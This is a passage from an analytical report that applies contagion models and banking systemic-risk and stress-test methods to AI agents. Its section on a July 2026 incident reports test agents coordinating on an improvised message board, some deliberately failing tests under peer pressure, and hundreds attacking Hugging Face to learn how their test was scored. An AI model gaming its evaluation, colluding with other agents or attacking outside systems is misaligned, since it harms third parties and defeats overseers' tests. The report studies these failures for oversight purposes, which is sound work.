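A patient usually recovers without outside help, at a rate that doctors can estimate from earlier patients. An agent recovers when it notices a contradiction, when somebody corrects it, or when its session ends. Wu and colleagues count a session as recovered if an operator has shut it off or reset it, but warn that this doesn't show the agent corrected itself. A lack of harm doesn't show recovery either. In one set of 60 runs in which the exposure was cut short, a DeepSeek model took no prohibited action, but it also finished none of the tasks safely. It timed out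 in 22 runs, and the other 38 ended unresolved.

An error can also keep spreading after the session that introduced it has ended, for example when an agent writes a wrong price into a database. If 30 agents read that price over the next month, and each has a 10% chance of writing it somewhere else where 30 more will read it, then *R* is 3, even though no session was infectious for more than a few minutes. Cholera presents the same difficulty, because contaminated water can go on infecting people who have had no contact with a patient. For agents, the natural response is to treat files and records as members of the population with their own recovery rates, which neither of the two agent models does explicitly.

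Agents are much easier to cure than people in one respect. The standard epidemic equations treat each recovery as a separate event, but a provider that fixes a model can change every agent running on it at once. This helps only if the fault lies in the model, because repaired agents will reread any false claim left in their records.

### What immunity is

Neither agent model assumes the lifelong immunity that people have after measles. Wu and colleagues state that recovery gives no lasting immunity, and Niu and colleagues let corrections lapse at a set rate. A new session usually starts without the old one's conversation, so it can repeat a mistake that was corrected an hour earlier. The SIS column of the first table is therefore a better guide for many agents than the single-outbreak column. Under SIS, a fault with an *R* of 1.2 would keep 17% of agents wrong indefinitely.

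Fewer agents would spread a false claim if they remembered corrections. If a correction lasts ten times as long as the mistake it replaces, as in Niu and colleagues' simulations, a simple version of the model with an *R* of 2 settles with about 4.5% of agents spreading the claim at any moment, compared with 50% if agents forget corrections at once. The threshold for spread stays the same, because at the start no agent has a correction to remember. To change the threshold, agents must hold the correction before the claim arrives, as with a vaccine. A company can easily arrange this for a known false claim by adding a line to every agent's instructions, but not for a mistake that nobody has noticed.

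Agents on one foundation model may also lack the variety that slows many diseases, such as some people's partial resistance to a virus, because copies of a model share much the same weaknesses. Kim and colleagues found that models tend to accept wrong answers they would have given themselves, so *q* is probably highest when the sender and recipient run on the same model. Wu and colleagues' matrix has a separate entry for each pair of models and could be used to test this, but none of the entries have been measured yet.

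Longer memory carries its own risk. An agent that keeps its records for a month keeps corrections for that long, but it also keeps any uncorrected mistakes and can keep passing them to other agents the whole time.

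## Interconnectedness: measuring who depends on whom, and telling spread from a shared cause

Models of contagion and epidemics need a map of who is connected to whom. Bank supervisors can build one in two ways. They can ask banks what they own and owe, which reveals actual links but only a few times a year. They can also infer links from market prices, which change every day but move together for many reasons besides links.

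### Counting links between banks

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, uses reported figures to score the world's largest banks. The score has five categories, each worth 20%:

- Size. The bank's total exposures.
- Interconnectedness. What it has lent to other financial firms, what it has borrowed from them, and the securities it has issued.
- Substitutability. Its share of services that customers might struggle to get elsewhere, such as making payments and holding clients' securities.
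- Complexity. Its privately negotiated derivatives, its trading securities, and assets with no clear market price.
- Cross-border activity. Its claims and debts in other countries.

For each indicator *k* in these categories, supervisors divide the bank's amount by the total for a sample of large banks. They then take a weighted average of these shares:

score = 10,000 × Σₖ *w*ₖ · (bank's amount)ₖ / (sample total)ₖ

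Suppose a bank has 3% of the sample's total size, 2% of its interconnectedness, 4% of its substitutability, 3% of its complexity and 2.5% of its cross-border activity. The average is 2.9%, or 290 basis points, so the bank's score is 290. A bank that scores 130 or more counts as globally systemically important and must hold extra capital equal to between 1% and 3.5% of its risk-weighted assets, depending on its score. This bank would have to hold an extra 1.5%.

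Anyone with the figures can recalculate the score, and a bank can see which activities raise it. But the interconnectedness category adds up a bank's lending to other financial firms without recording which firms borrowed. A bank that has lent 100 to one borrower scores the same as one that has lent 1 to each of 100 borrowers, although losses spread very differently through the two networks. Banks can also lower their scores by shrinking their balance sheets at year end.

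The Committee caps scores in the substitutability category, so a bank with an average share of 15% of these services scores the same as one with 5%. The cap affects only the banks that customers would find hardest to replace.

### Suppliers that many firms share

The Basel score leaves out companies that are not banks, such as the cloud providers that host banks' software. The EU covers these in its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. Financial firms must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and send it to their supervisors. Supervisors use these registers to decide which suppliers are critical, based on how much damage a supplier's failure would do, which firms rely on it and for what, and how easily those firms could replace it.

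In November 2025 they named 19 critical suppliers, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. None of the 19 was mainly a developer of AI models, although some of the cloud companies sell access to models. Supervisors can inspect a critical supplier and make recommendations. If the supplier refuses to follow them, national authorities can ultimately tell banks to stop using it.

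Britain has similar powers but had not used them by the spring of 2026. A 2023 law allows the Treasury to designate "critical third parties", and the regulators' rules for them took effect in January 2025. Parliament's Treasury Committee wanted the major AI and cloud providers designated by the end of 2026. CNA (2026) reported in April that the Treasury expected to make its first decisions during 2026 but would not say which companies it was considering. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reported that the Treasury was still gathering evidence.

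The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said on 1 April that financial firms had not yet deployed AI agents in ways that posed a systemic risk, though it warned that the risk could grow quickly. This gives some support for delaying designation, but waiting for better evidence is a weak reason for delay when designation would give regulators more power to obtain it.

### Reading connections from market prices

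The best-known price measures start from value at risk (VaR), the loss that a firm or market exceeds on only a small share of days, such as one in 100. In their 2016 paper *CoVaR*, Tobias Adrian and Markus Brunnermeier calculated the value at risk of the whole financial system on days when one bank is in trouble, and compared it with the system's value at risk when that bank is having an ordinary day:

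ΔCoVaR = VaR(system, given that the bank is at its own VaR) − VaR(system, given that the bank is at its median)

A ΔCoVaR of 2% means that the system's bad days are worse by 2 percentage points when this bank is in distress.

Marginal expected shortfall (MES), which Viral Acharya and colleagues proposed, reverses the condition. It is the average loss on a bank's shares on the worst 5% of days for the market:

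MES = E[ loss on the bank's shares | market in its worst 5% of days ]

SRISK, which Christian Brownlees and Robert Engle developed, estimates how much capital a bank would lack in a crisis:

SRISK = *k* · *D* − (1 − *k*) · *W* · (1 − LRMES)

*D* is the bank's debt, *W* is the market value of its shares, and *k* is the capital it needs as a share of its assets, usually 8%. LRMES is the fraction of its share value the bank would lose in a long market slump, often defined as a 40% fall over six months. If a bank has debts of 1,000 and its shares fall in value from 100 to 50, it needs 80 of capital against the debt alone. The remaining 50 of share value covers 46 of this, leaving a shortfall of 34.

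Which bank is the most dangerous can depend on the measure used. The table compares three invented banks whose returns follow a normal distribution, in a market with a daily standard deviation of 1%. Each bank's shares are worth 100. Beta is the typical percentage move in a bank's shares when the market moves by 1%.

| Bank | Correlation with market | Daily standard deviation | Beta | Debt | ΔCoVaR | MES | SRISK |
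|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1% | 0.8 | 1,000 | **1.9%** | 1.7% | 19 |
| B | 0.5 | 2% | 1.0 | 1,000 | 1.2% | **2.1%** | 25 |
| C | 0.6 | 1% | 0.6 | 2,000 | 1.4% | 1.2% | **92** |

Each bank ranks highest on one measure. With normal returns, ΔCoVaR depends only on the bank's correlation with the market. A more volatile bank has a larger value at risk, but each 1% it loses predicts a smaller fall in the market, and the two effects cancel. MES depends on beta, and SRISK here depends mostly on debt.

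Francis Diebold and Kamil Yilmaz measured connections among many firms at once. They fitted a model that predicts each firm's volatility from the recent volatility of all the firms. They then calculated *d*ᵢⱼ, the share of the prediction error for firm *i* that is attributable to shocks at firm *j*. With *N* firms, their connectedness index is

index = (1/*N*) · Σ *d*ᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs where *i* and *j* differ

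If the method attributes 20% of firm 1's error to firm 2 and 30% of firm 2's error to firm 1, the index is the average, 25%. This doesn't necessarily mean that either firm affects the other. In a common version of the method, two firms that never deal with each other have an index of 39% if their shocks have a correlation of 0.8 because both depend on the economy.

### Do the rankings add anything?

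In 2013, Sylvain Benoit and three colleagues compared these measures for American financial firms in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Systemic Risk Measures*. They found that different measures identified different firms as systemically important. They also found that the rankings largely matched those from sorting firms by market risk or liabilities, and that a single factor explained most of the variation in each measure.

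In *Can We Prove a Bank Guilty of Creating Systemic Risk?* (2016), Jon Danielsson and colleagues argued that, because extra capital is costly, a regulator should be able to show that a bank really creates systemic risk before requiring it to hold more. In their tests of CoVaR and MES, estimation error alone made it impossible to identify the riskiest banks reliably. The estimates rest on very few observations because days of extreme stress are rare by definition.

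Brownlees and Engle reported that SRISK ranked Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac, Morgan Stanley, Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers among the largest contributors to systemic risk as early as 2005. Adrian and Brunnermeier calculated that a forward-looking version of their measure at the end of 2006 would have predicted more than a third of the ΔCoVaR seen during the crisis. These results are impressive, but the five firms were also heavily indebted, and a simple debt-to-equity ratio would probably have identified most of them.

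The disagreement between rankings is less damaging than it seems, because the measures capture different risks. One bank can suffer most when markets fall, while another's distress coincides with the worst days for everyone else. The more serious criticism is that supervisors can get much the same information from a bank's size, debt and beta, which are easier to explain to the bank.

Adrian and Brunnermeier also acknowledged that CoVaR cannot distinguish a bank that causes trouble from one that merely suffers at the same time as others. They considered this an advantage, because a hundred small funds with the same investments can be as dangerous as one big fund, even though no single small fund could cause a crisis. This is a good argument for making such funds hold larger reserves, but it doesn't help in deciding whether to cut the links between them.

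### What to measure for AI

AI models have no share prices, so a supervisor would have to start with reported links. The Basel categories translate fairly naturally to AI providers:

| Basel category | Possible counterpart for an AI provider |
|---|---|
| Size | Share of a sector's tasks that run on its models |
| Interconnectedness | Number of firms that depend on its models, directly or through other software |
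| Substitutability | Time that customers need to switch, and spare capacity at rival providers |
| Complexity | Time that outsiders need to find and fix a fault in its models |
| Cross-border activity | Number of countries whose essential services use its models |

The obvious source for most of these would be a register of which firms use which model for which function. It would have to trace software back to the model inside it. Suppose 100 banks each use one AI system for fraud checks, with 30 buying from provider A, 20 from B and 10 from C. The other 40 buy from ten software companies with four customers each. Counting only direct suppliers, the market looks varied. The usual measure of concentration is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each supplier's share. This gives the number of equally large suppliers that would be just as concentrated, which here is 6.4.

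If all ten software companies turn out to run on A's model, A has 70% of the market and the equivalent number of suppliers falls to 1.9. If A went down, B and C, which together serve 30 customers, would have to more than triple their capacity to take on A's 70. Few of A's customers would know in advance whether that was possible. A regulator could find out by asking firms to run on their second-choice model for a day, as they already do with backup data centres.

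The last counterpart is a matrix of joint errors, in which the entry *J*ᵢⱼ is the chance that models *i* and *j* both fail on the same day. If *w*ᵢ is the share of firms that depend on model *i*, the chance that two randomly chosen firms are both in trouble on a given day is

Σ *w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ · *J*ᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs, including each model with itself

Suppose each model has a fault that stops all its customers on 1% of days, and any two models fail together on 0.1% of days. The chance that two randomly chosen customers are stopped on the same day is 0.59% if three providers have shares of 70%, 20% and 10%, and 0.40% if their shares are equal. With very many small providers, it approaches the 0.1% rate at which different models fail together. The register supplies the shares, but only records of failures can supply the failure rates. Researchers have compared models' wrong answers on exam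 questions, but those comparisons are weak evidence about outages or faults in live use.

The European Central Bank examined shared AI providers in a paper of 18 November 2026, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry and the real economy*. According to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026), the paper found that financial firms increasingly rely on a small group of AI model and cloud providers, which could expose them to the same risks even when they use AI for different tasks. Banks are also exposed indirectly, through borrowers whose businesses AI is changing. The paper called for better data on AI use and stronger oversight of critical providers.

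The available data are thin. About 20% of EU enterprises used at least one AI technology in 2025, up about 6.5 percentage points in a year, but that figure doesn't show which models they used. The ECB paper also warned that surveys use different definitions and questions, so their results are not directly comparable. A 2024 survey by the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority came closer to measuring dependence on particular providers. The three most common model providers accounted for 44% of all the providers that firms named, up from 18% two years earlier. But each mention counts equally, whether the provider runs a bank's payment checks or summarizes its meetings.

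The EU's register of contracts covers subcontractors behind critical functions, but its standard list of service types has entries for cloud hosting and software and none for AI models. No supervisor appears to collect data on which model version each function uses, how long firms have actually taken to switch, or which firms' AI systems failed on the same day. Nor does anyone seem to record how often one company's AI agents read what another's have written.

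### Why failing together proves little

Even complete records of failures would not settle why two firms' agents fail on the same days. One firm's agents may be harming the other's, or something else may be harming both.

Kristin Forbes and Roberto Rigobon showed in *No Contagion, Only Interdependence* (2002) how easily a shift in correlation can mislead. Economists had often taken a jump in the correlation between two stock markets during a crisis as evidence of contagion. Suppose that market Y always moves by a fixed fraction of market X's movement, plus some noise of its own. If X becomes more volatile, X explains more of Y's movement, so the correlation rises although the link between them is exactly as before. If *ρ* is the ordinary correlation and X's variance increases by a proportion *δ*, the measured correlation becomes

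*ρ* · √( (1 + *δ*) / (1 + *δ* · *ρ*²) )

A tenfold increase in variance (a *δ* of 9) raises an ordinary correlation of 0.3 to 0.7. Forbes and Rigobon corrected for this effect in data from the American crash of 1987, the Mexican devaluation of 1994 and the Asian crisis of 1997. They found almost no contagion, and concluded that the markets had been closely connected all along.

Their correction assumes that the trouble starts in a known market, that nothing else affects both markets, and that the second market doesn't affect the first in return. Giancarlo Corsetti and colleagues later argued that it also made restrictive assumptions about the noise, which biased the test against finding contagion. With looser assumptions, they found some contagion from Hong Kong in 1997. The basic warning still applies to AI. If the errors of two agent systems become more correlated during a week of unusual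 inputs, the inputs alone may explain the increase, without any change in how the systems affect each other.

Charles Manski's *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993) describes a deeper obstacle, the reflection problem. People in a group may behave alike because they respond to one another's behaviour, because they respond to one another's characteristics, or because they have similar characteristics or circumstances. Manski compared the difficulty of telling these reasons apart to watching a person and their mirror image move together without understanding optics.

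A little algebra shows why averages don't help. Let *m* be the share of a group of agents that misbehaves, *c* the share that would misbehave because of their shared circumstances alone, and *b* the strength of imitation. Then *m* = *c* + *b* · *m*, so

*m* = *c* / (1 − *b*)

Suppose 40% of agents misbehave. One explanation is a bad task with no imitation, where *c* is 40% and *b* is 0. Another is a less harmful task with strong imitation, where *c* is 20% and *b* is 0.5. Both fit the 40% rate exactly, however many agents we observe. But stopping the agents from communicating would change nothing under the first explanation and halve the misbehaviour under the second.

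Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Thomas extended the problem to networks in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (2011). They use the example of two friends who both jump off a bridge. One may have inspired the other, they may be friends because they both enjoy that kind of thing, or the bridge may be falling down. If an unrecorded trait affects both who becomes connected and how they behave, data on connections and behaviour alone can't separate these explanations without strong assumptions.

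They also showed that the reverse error can occur. People who copy their neighbours can end up with choices that match their own personal traits, because similar people tend to be neighbours. Similarly, a habit that AI agents pick up from each other might look like a property of the model they run on.

### The Hugging Face incident

The clearest test of these ideas so far is a July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, then investigated inside OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found and used a message board that agents had improvised. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about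 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, most of them trying to learn how the test was scored.

A shared cause could explain much of this. About 95% of the attackers ran on the same internal research model. OpenAI found that training had rewarded models for communicating through improvised channels, and that serious cases of this became much more common during one of the training runs behind that model. Many copies may therefore have been ready to look for a message board before one existed. The agents had set up another board about five hours before the main one, and the main board's founder didn't know about it.

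The agents also faced similar tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some of those were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. If the 93% figure counts each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. OpenAI also found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to take part, presumably because they had longer to look for a way round the problem.

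This is an example of the unrecorded trait that Shalizi and Thomas describe, except that here part of it is recorded. Suppose that half of all agents have impossible tasks. Of these, 50% find the board and 60% break the rules, whether or not they find it. Of the other agents, 5% find the board and 5% break the rules. Then 55% of the agents on the board break the rules, compared with 24% of those who never found it, even though messages have no effect.

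The timing is harder to explain without influence between agents. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Participation rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours, after one agent had confirmed a way in and others had shared it. OpenAI had started agents in batches over several days, so they had been working for different lengths of time, yet they switched to the attack together. The messages on the board changed that morning, while the agents' model and tasks stayed the same.

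Some agents also did things their own tasks gave them no reason to do. Several risked failing their tests so that others could learn from the result, in some cases after other agents pressed them to. One agent asked the board whether it should email a dataset's owner to request access. Another objected that this would be manipulative, and the first agent dropped the idea. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with a single coordinating agent.

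METR found that one habit arose through both independent invention and copying. At least two agents separately thought of creating personal mailboxes on the board. Hours later, a third agent looked at another's mailbox, noted the new convention and made one for itself. The investigators needed the agents' recorded reasoning to tell invention from copying, because counting mailboxes would not have revealed the difference.

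That reasoning is useful but not conclusive. The investigators had AI agents label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, with more than one label allowed per agent. The labels had 97 agents wanting information about the scoring, 25 following an assignment and 21 wanting to help other agents. This looks like mostly a shared goal, with a little influence between agents. But an agent could have got from the board the idea that Hugging Face held clues to the scoring. METR did not check the labels in detail and warns that its analysis agents tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were reading about.

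Agents can also be wrong about their influence on one another. The founder of the main board apparently concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment, although its own messages had drawn in many of them. Another agent's stated reasons for continuing the attack, "task impossible, peers doing it", included both a shared cause and the influence of other agents.

OpenAI searched for transcripts of agents using the board and selected roughly 1,200, of which 1,074 came from the internal model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells to the public. If about 5% of the 700 attackers ran on Sol, then about three in ten Sol agents on the board joined the attack, compared with about six in ten of the others. Both groups had access to the same board, so the model probably mattered too. But these figures are rounded, and the Sol agents may have had smaller budgets or arrived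 at different times.

The evidence strongly suggests that messages determined when most agents attacked and which target they chose. It doesn't show how many would have broken the rules in some other way if they had worked alone, or whether agents were following the example of others or just using information the others shared. Cutting the message channel would help in both cases, but training agents to resist peer pressure would help only if they were following an example.

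The most useful missing evidence is about the agents that never reached the board. METR's transcripts cover only those that did, so they contain no comparison group. If OpenAI spread even 20,000 agents evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 would have had a task that no model has ever solved, and most of those can't have been among the 1,200 that reached the board. Counting how many of the rest tried to break out on their own would give a good first estimate of what the model and the task can cause without a message board.

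### Experiments that would separate the causes

Three kinds of experiment could separate a shared cause from spread. All three would need simulated targets and a sealed network.

| Experiment | Result if the cause is only shared | Result if agents influence one another |
|---|---|---|
| Give a random half of the agents access to a board | The same rate of rule-breaking in both halves | A higher rate with access |
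| Plant a unique, harmless marker with a few agents | The marker stays with them | It appears in other agents' work |
| Run many separate groups on the same tasks | Similar numbers of cases in each group | Almost no cases in some groups and very many in others |

If the experimenter assigns access to the board at random, agents with impossible tasks cannot skew the comparison by seeking it out. If 5% of agents break the rules without access and 20% with it, an experiment on independent agents would need about 75 in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But agents that share a board are not independent. In groups of 20 whose members' behaviour has a correlation of 0.5, the experiment would need about 770 agents, or 39 groups, in each half. For some purposes, the 1,200 agents on one board count as a single observation.

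Markers show whether information travelled, much as small genetic changes in a virus help epidemiologists work out who infected whom. Wu and colleagues tested their shared network with three freshly generated text strings. They first confirmed that the receiving environment did not have the strings and could not read them, then sent them and checked that they arrived intact. When they disconnected the receiver from the network, the strings no longer got through.

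A shared marker is good evidence of copying only if it is arbitrary. Nearly all the messages on the Hugging Face attackers' board began with the same prefix, but the prefix made messages easier to find, so copies of one model might have chosen it independently. Wu and colleagues suggest that a hidden channel may have led so many agents to use the same board, but note that common inputs or independent discovery could also explain it.

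When agents work in separate groups, influence among them can be detected from how rule-breaking clusters, without reading any messages. Suppose that 50 groups of 20 agents have the same mix of tasks and that 10% of all agents break the rules. If agents act independently, about one group in eight will have no rule-breakers, and only about one in 400 will have seven or more. Several groups with 15 rule-breakers would be strong evidence of spread, provided that nothing else, such as a broken server, had affected only those groups.

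In a 2006 study, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts randomly assigned over 14,000 visitors to a website to choose among unknown songs, either independently or in one of eight separate "worlds" where they could see what others in their world had downloaded. Seeing others' choices made popular songs more popular and made success harder to predict. Every world had the same songs, so differences in quality could not explain why the rankings differed between worlds.

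Experimenters can separate the effect of an example from the effect of the information it contains by keeping the information fixed. Wu and colleagues exposed agents to another session's unsafe work, and also gave them the same prohibited goal as a direct request, with the same target and tools. Agents carried out the prohibited action 5 to 45 percentage points more often when it appeared as work in progress than when it was requested directly. A 5-point difference is only one scenario out of 20, so the effect may be negligible for some models, but the high end of the range suggests that the form of the message has a large effect.

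Software agents also allow an experiment that is impossible with people. A company can save an agent's complete state just before the agent reads a message, then run it many times with the message and many times without it. Because the model, task and history are the same, the difference in behavior is the effect of the message on that agent at that moment. Companies would need to keep the saved states and accurate timestamps. METR had neither and had to reconstruct the time of each action from clues in the transcripts. Its estimates were usually within a minute but sometimes hours off, which is enough to reverse the apparent order of cause and effect.

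After the incident, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal model and restricted access to it. This was a sensible precaution, but it kept METR from running the model and ruled out replaying the agents. OpenAI could still compare the records of agents that had the same model, task and budget but differed in whether they found the board. Agents that found it may have been more inclined to explore, so the comparison would tend to exaggerate the effect of the messages. A small difference would therefore be good evidence that the model and the tasks were enough to explain the behavior without the messages.

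## Stress tests of a whole system

Supervisors can use maps of dependencies and records of failures to study existing links and past events. They use stress tests to assess whether a firm or a system would survive a severe scenario that hasn't happened. Most stress tests examine banks one at a time, but central banks have recently begun to run exercises in which firms' reactions affect one another. British authorities are now adapting both kinds of test to AI.

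### Testing one bank

The supervisor first writes a scenario, usually a deep recession lasting two or three years, as a set of paths for unemployment, house prices, share prices and interest rates. In the US scenario for 2026, unemployment rises to 10% and house prices fall by about 30%. The bank or the supervisor then estimates the losses. For loans, the usual formula is

loss = amount lent × chance of default × share lost on each default

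Suppose a bank has capital of 60 and has lent 400 in mortgages and 200 to businesses. In the scenario, 8% of the mortgages default and the bank loses a quarter of each, or 8 in total. Among the business loans, 12% default and the bank loses half of each, or 12 in total. It also loses 5 on trading, which brings its losses to 25. It earns 15 from its ordinary business, so its capital falls by 10, to 50.

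The last step compares the bank's remaining capital with a required minimum. Supervisors divide capital by risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. If losses reduce capital from 60 to 50, and this total rises from 500 to 520 because borrowers have become riskier, the bank's ratio falls from 12% to 9.6%. The minimum in the US test is 4.5%, so the bank passes.

But the bank may want to raise its ratio from 9.6% back to 12%. To do that without new capital, it would have to cut its risk-weighted assets by about a fifth, to 417. If every bank did this, businesses across the country would lose their credit and the recession would be worse than the one in the scenario. All the banks could therefore pass a test that was too mild because it left out their own reactions.

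*Stress tests and ways forward*, a lecture by Hałaj, a stress-test expert at the European Central Bank, lists several known gaps in stress tests. Tests usually hold each bank's balance sheet fixed, which makes banks easier to compare. They also tend to look at either losses or withdrawals, although losses frighten depositors into withdrawing money, which forces banks to sell assets at a loss. Supervisors have mostly tested banks, funds and clearing houses separately, partly because different authorities are responsible for them.

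### Asking firms how they would react

The first exercise to combine these reactions and involve the firms themselves took place in Britain from June 2023 to November 2024. According to the Bank of England (2024), which ran it, about 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses. They accounted for over 60% of trading in gilts (British government bonds). The Bank wanted to know how the markets would cope, so no firm could pass or fail.

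The scenario lasted ten working days. A geopolitical crisis raised gilt yields by 1.15 percentage points and the extra interest on good-quality corporate bonds by 1.3 points. Each move was close to the largest on record, and they happened at the same time. A mid-sized hedge fund also defaulted. Participants received daily figures for about 40 market variables and applied them to their actual positions on 31 October 2023.

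In the first round, each firm worked out its losses and need for cash, and told the Bank what it would do. The Bank added up the answers, scaled them to the whole market, and compared what each firm expected of others with what those others said they would do. It then made the scenario worse to reflect the combined reactions, with corporate bonds falling further and short-term loans and hedges becoming harder to get. In the second round, firms said how they would change their plans.

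The falling prices led to about £94 billion of margin calls, which require firms on the losing side of a trade to post collateral. The non-bank firms met most of their immediate needs by pledging about £80 billion of securities, but they did more damage when they started rebuilding their reserves. Funds that use borrowed money to help pension schemes match their assets to future pension payments asked those schemes for £16.5 billion. Many schemes raised the money by withdrawing it from other funds, which forced corporate bond funds to sell about £7 billion of assets.

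The Bank estimated that about half of these sales would be in sterling markets, where other firms were selling too. Banks were willing to hold only about £4 billion of sterling corporate bonds in total, and five banks accounted for 85% of that. The exercise found that the market could "jump to illiquidity", with sellers arriving much faster than buyers.

A pension scheme that sold bonds to meet a demand for cash was acting sensibly, and a test of that scheme alone would show that it could raise the money. The problem appears only when somebody compares all the planned sales with the amount the banks would buy.

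The exercise also showed that many non-banks wrongly expected to be able to borrow more through repo, which is short-term borrowing against bonds that many of them rely on. Banks would renew existing repo for almost all participating clients but give additional repo to fewer than 20% of them. The banks had the money but worried about which client might default next.

The gilt market coped slightly better. Sales used up 70% of what banks would absorb before demanding a wider margin between their buying and selling prices. If the markets that banks use to hedge their gilts had deteriorated severely, the figure would have been 130%. The result also became outdated quickly, because hedge funds were net lenders of cash in the gilt repo market on the date the exercise used but became large borrowers during 2024, before the Bank published its findings.

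Two rounds of reactions may also be too few. In the earlier example of funds selling shares to meet a borrowing limit, if each price fall caused another half as large, counting only two rounds would give a total fall of 1.75% instead of 2%. If each fall caused another nine tenths as large, two rounds would give 2.7% instead of 10%. A short exercise is therefore least accurate for systems with strong feedback, which most need testing.

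### The French exercise

The Banque de France and Bank of England's *System-wide stress testing* (2026), a report to the G7, compares the British exercise with one that the French authorities began in October 2025. The French chose participants by size, how closely they were connected to other participants, and how well they represented their sector. The French shock also lasts ten working days and is meant to be so severe that it would occur only once in 1,000 such periods.

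Participants in the French exercise receive market prices but no explanation, which the report calls a "fog-of-war" assumption. In the British exercise, the hedge fund's default caused much of the banks' reluctance to lend, so that result came partly from the scenario's story. Leaving out the story removes this influence, but people in a real crisis hear news and rumours and act on them.

The French authorities also combine the firms' answers with a model of their own. A model can be rerun within days when conditions change, whereas collecting and checking firms' answers takes many months. But a model relies on assumptions about behaviour that firms can describe themselves. The French model helped to set the size of the shock, and it can estimate how firms outside the exercise would react and how far the sales reported by participants would move prices.

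The French exercise was due to finish in the summer of 2026, so the report to the G7 gives only early findings. As in Britain, participants' expectations about margin calls and borrowing differed widely from one another and from what happened in the exercise. The French findings also point to money market funds, which firms treat almost as cash, as a source of money that many would use at the same time.

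Both exercises depend on firms predicting their own behaviour. The Bank of England thought that decision-makers might be more cautious in a real crisis, and the Banque de France and Bank of England note that firms may check their answers less carefully when nothing depends on them. But if the answers affected firms' requirements, firms would have a reason to make themselves look safe, so a voluntary exercise with no penalties probably gets more honest answers, even if they are rougher.

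### What the record shows

The best-known success is the American test of 2009. Investors could not tell which large banks were solvent, so supervisors tested 19 of them against a recession worse than forecasters expected and published the results for each bank. The supervisors estimated potential losses of about $600 billion over two years and told ten banks to raise a combined $75 billion of capital. The Treasury promised to supply capital to any bank that could not raise it. Nearly all of the ten raised it without new government money, and the panic eased.

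The scenario was not very harsh. It assumed that unemployment would average 8.9% in 2009, and the actual average was 9.3%. Publishing the figures and promising the capital probably mattered more than the scenario's severity. Without the Treasury's promise, naming ten weak banks could have started runs on them.

A European test published in the summer of 2010 did much less to restore confidence. Supervisors tested 91 banks and failed seven. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed, but by the end of November Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks.

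Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that guaranteed a large share of American mortgages, had passed their regulator's stress test for years when the government took control of them in September 2008. Their rescue cost almost $190 billion. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, found two faults in the part of the test that predicted mortgage losses. The regulator never updated the model while the rule was in force, although the mortgage market was changing, and the scenario's fall in house prices was too small. Either fault would have led the test to underestimate the losses substantially.

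An AI evaluation can go out of date in the same way. If a company approves an agent using a fixed set of tasks and then gives it new tools and riskier customers, the agent can keep passing while the tasks become less representative of its actual use.

Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2014) reviewed the wider record in *Stress-testing macro stress testing* and concluded that tests of whole banking systems had failed to reveal the weaknesses behind the 2008 crisis. They argued that stress tests give poor early warning but can be quite effective in managing a crisis that has already begun. Just before a crisis, profits are high and defaults are rare, so models fitted to recent years predict small losses. Supervisors also find it hard to insist on a severe scenario when everything looks fine.

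All 32 banks passed the American test in 2026. The banks may be strong, but an easy test would give the same result. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the banking system is fragile, that a sound system always passes, and that the test would catch a fragile one half the time. A clean pass then lowers the chance of fragility to about 5%. If the test would catch only one fragile system in ten, a clean pass lowers it only to about 9%. We can't tell from the pass rate which of these tests the supervisor has, but past failures give some indication.

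Borio and his colleagues found that stress tests are weakest as early-warning tools, which is how an AI stress test held before any crisis would be used. The British exercise gives some reason for optimism, because its most useful finding did not depend on forecasting a crisis. The Bank learned, by asking both sides, that many firms were relying on loans that their banks did not intend to make. After the exercise, participants revised their assumptions about how their counterparties would behave.

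### Starting from the failure

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after interest rates rose and its bonds lost value. Depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. The bank was too small for the American stress test at the time, but the test would probably not have revealed the problem anyway, because the severe scenario for 2022 assumed a recession with very low interest rates.

A reverse stress test starts from a failure and works back to the scenarios that would cause it. At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank's unrealised losses on bonds were almost as large as its capital, so a reverse stress test would quickly have identified a rise in interest rates as a way for the bank to become insolvent. British regulators have required banks to carry out these tests since 2010.

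When the losses from each shock are known, the calculation is simple. Suppose a bank loses 3 for every standard deviation by which house prices fall, and 4 for every standard deviation by which interest rates rise. The two shocks are independent and normally distributed, and the bank fails if it loses 10. House prices alone would have to fall by 3.3 standard deviations, which has a chance of about 0.04%. Rates alone would have to rise by 2.5, a chance of 0.6%. But the bank also fails if prices fall by 1.2 and rates rise by 1.6, which is the most likely combination that causes a loss of 10. Across all combinations, the chance of failure is 2.3%, nearly four times the chance from interest rates alone.

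A supervisor who tested house prices and interest rates separately would miss most of the risk. A reverse stress test finds the combination of the two without anyone having to think of it beforehand.

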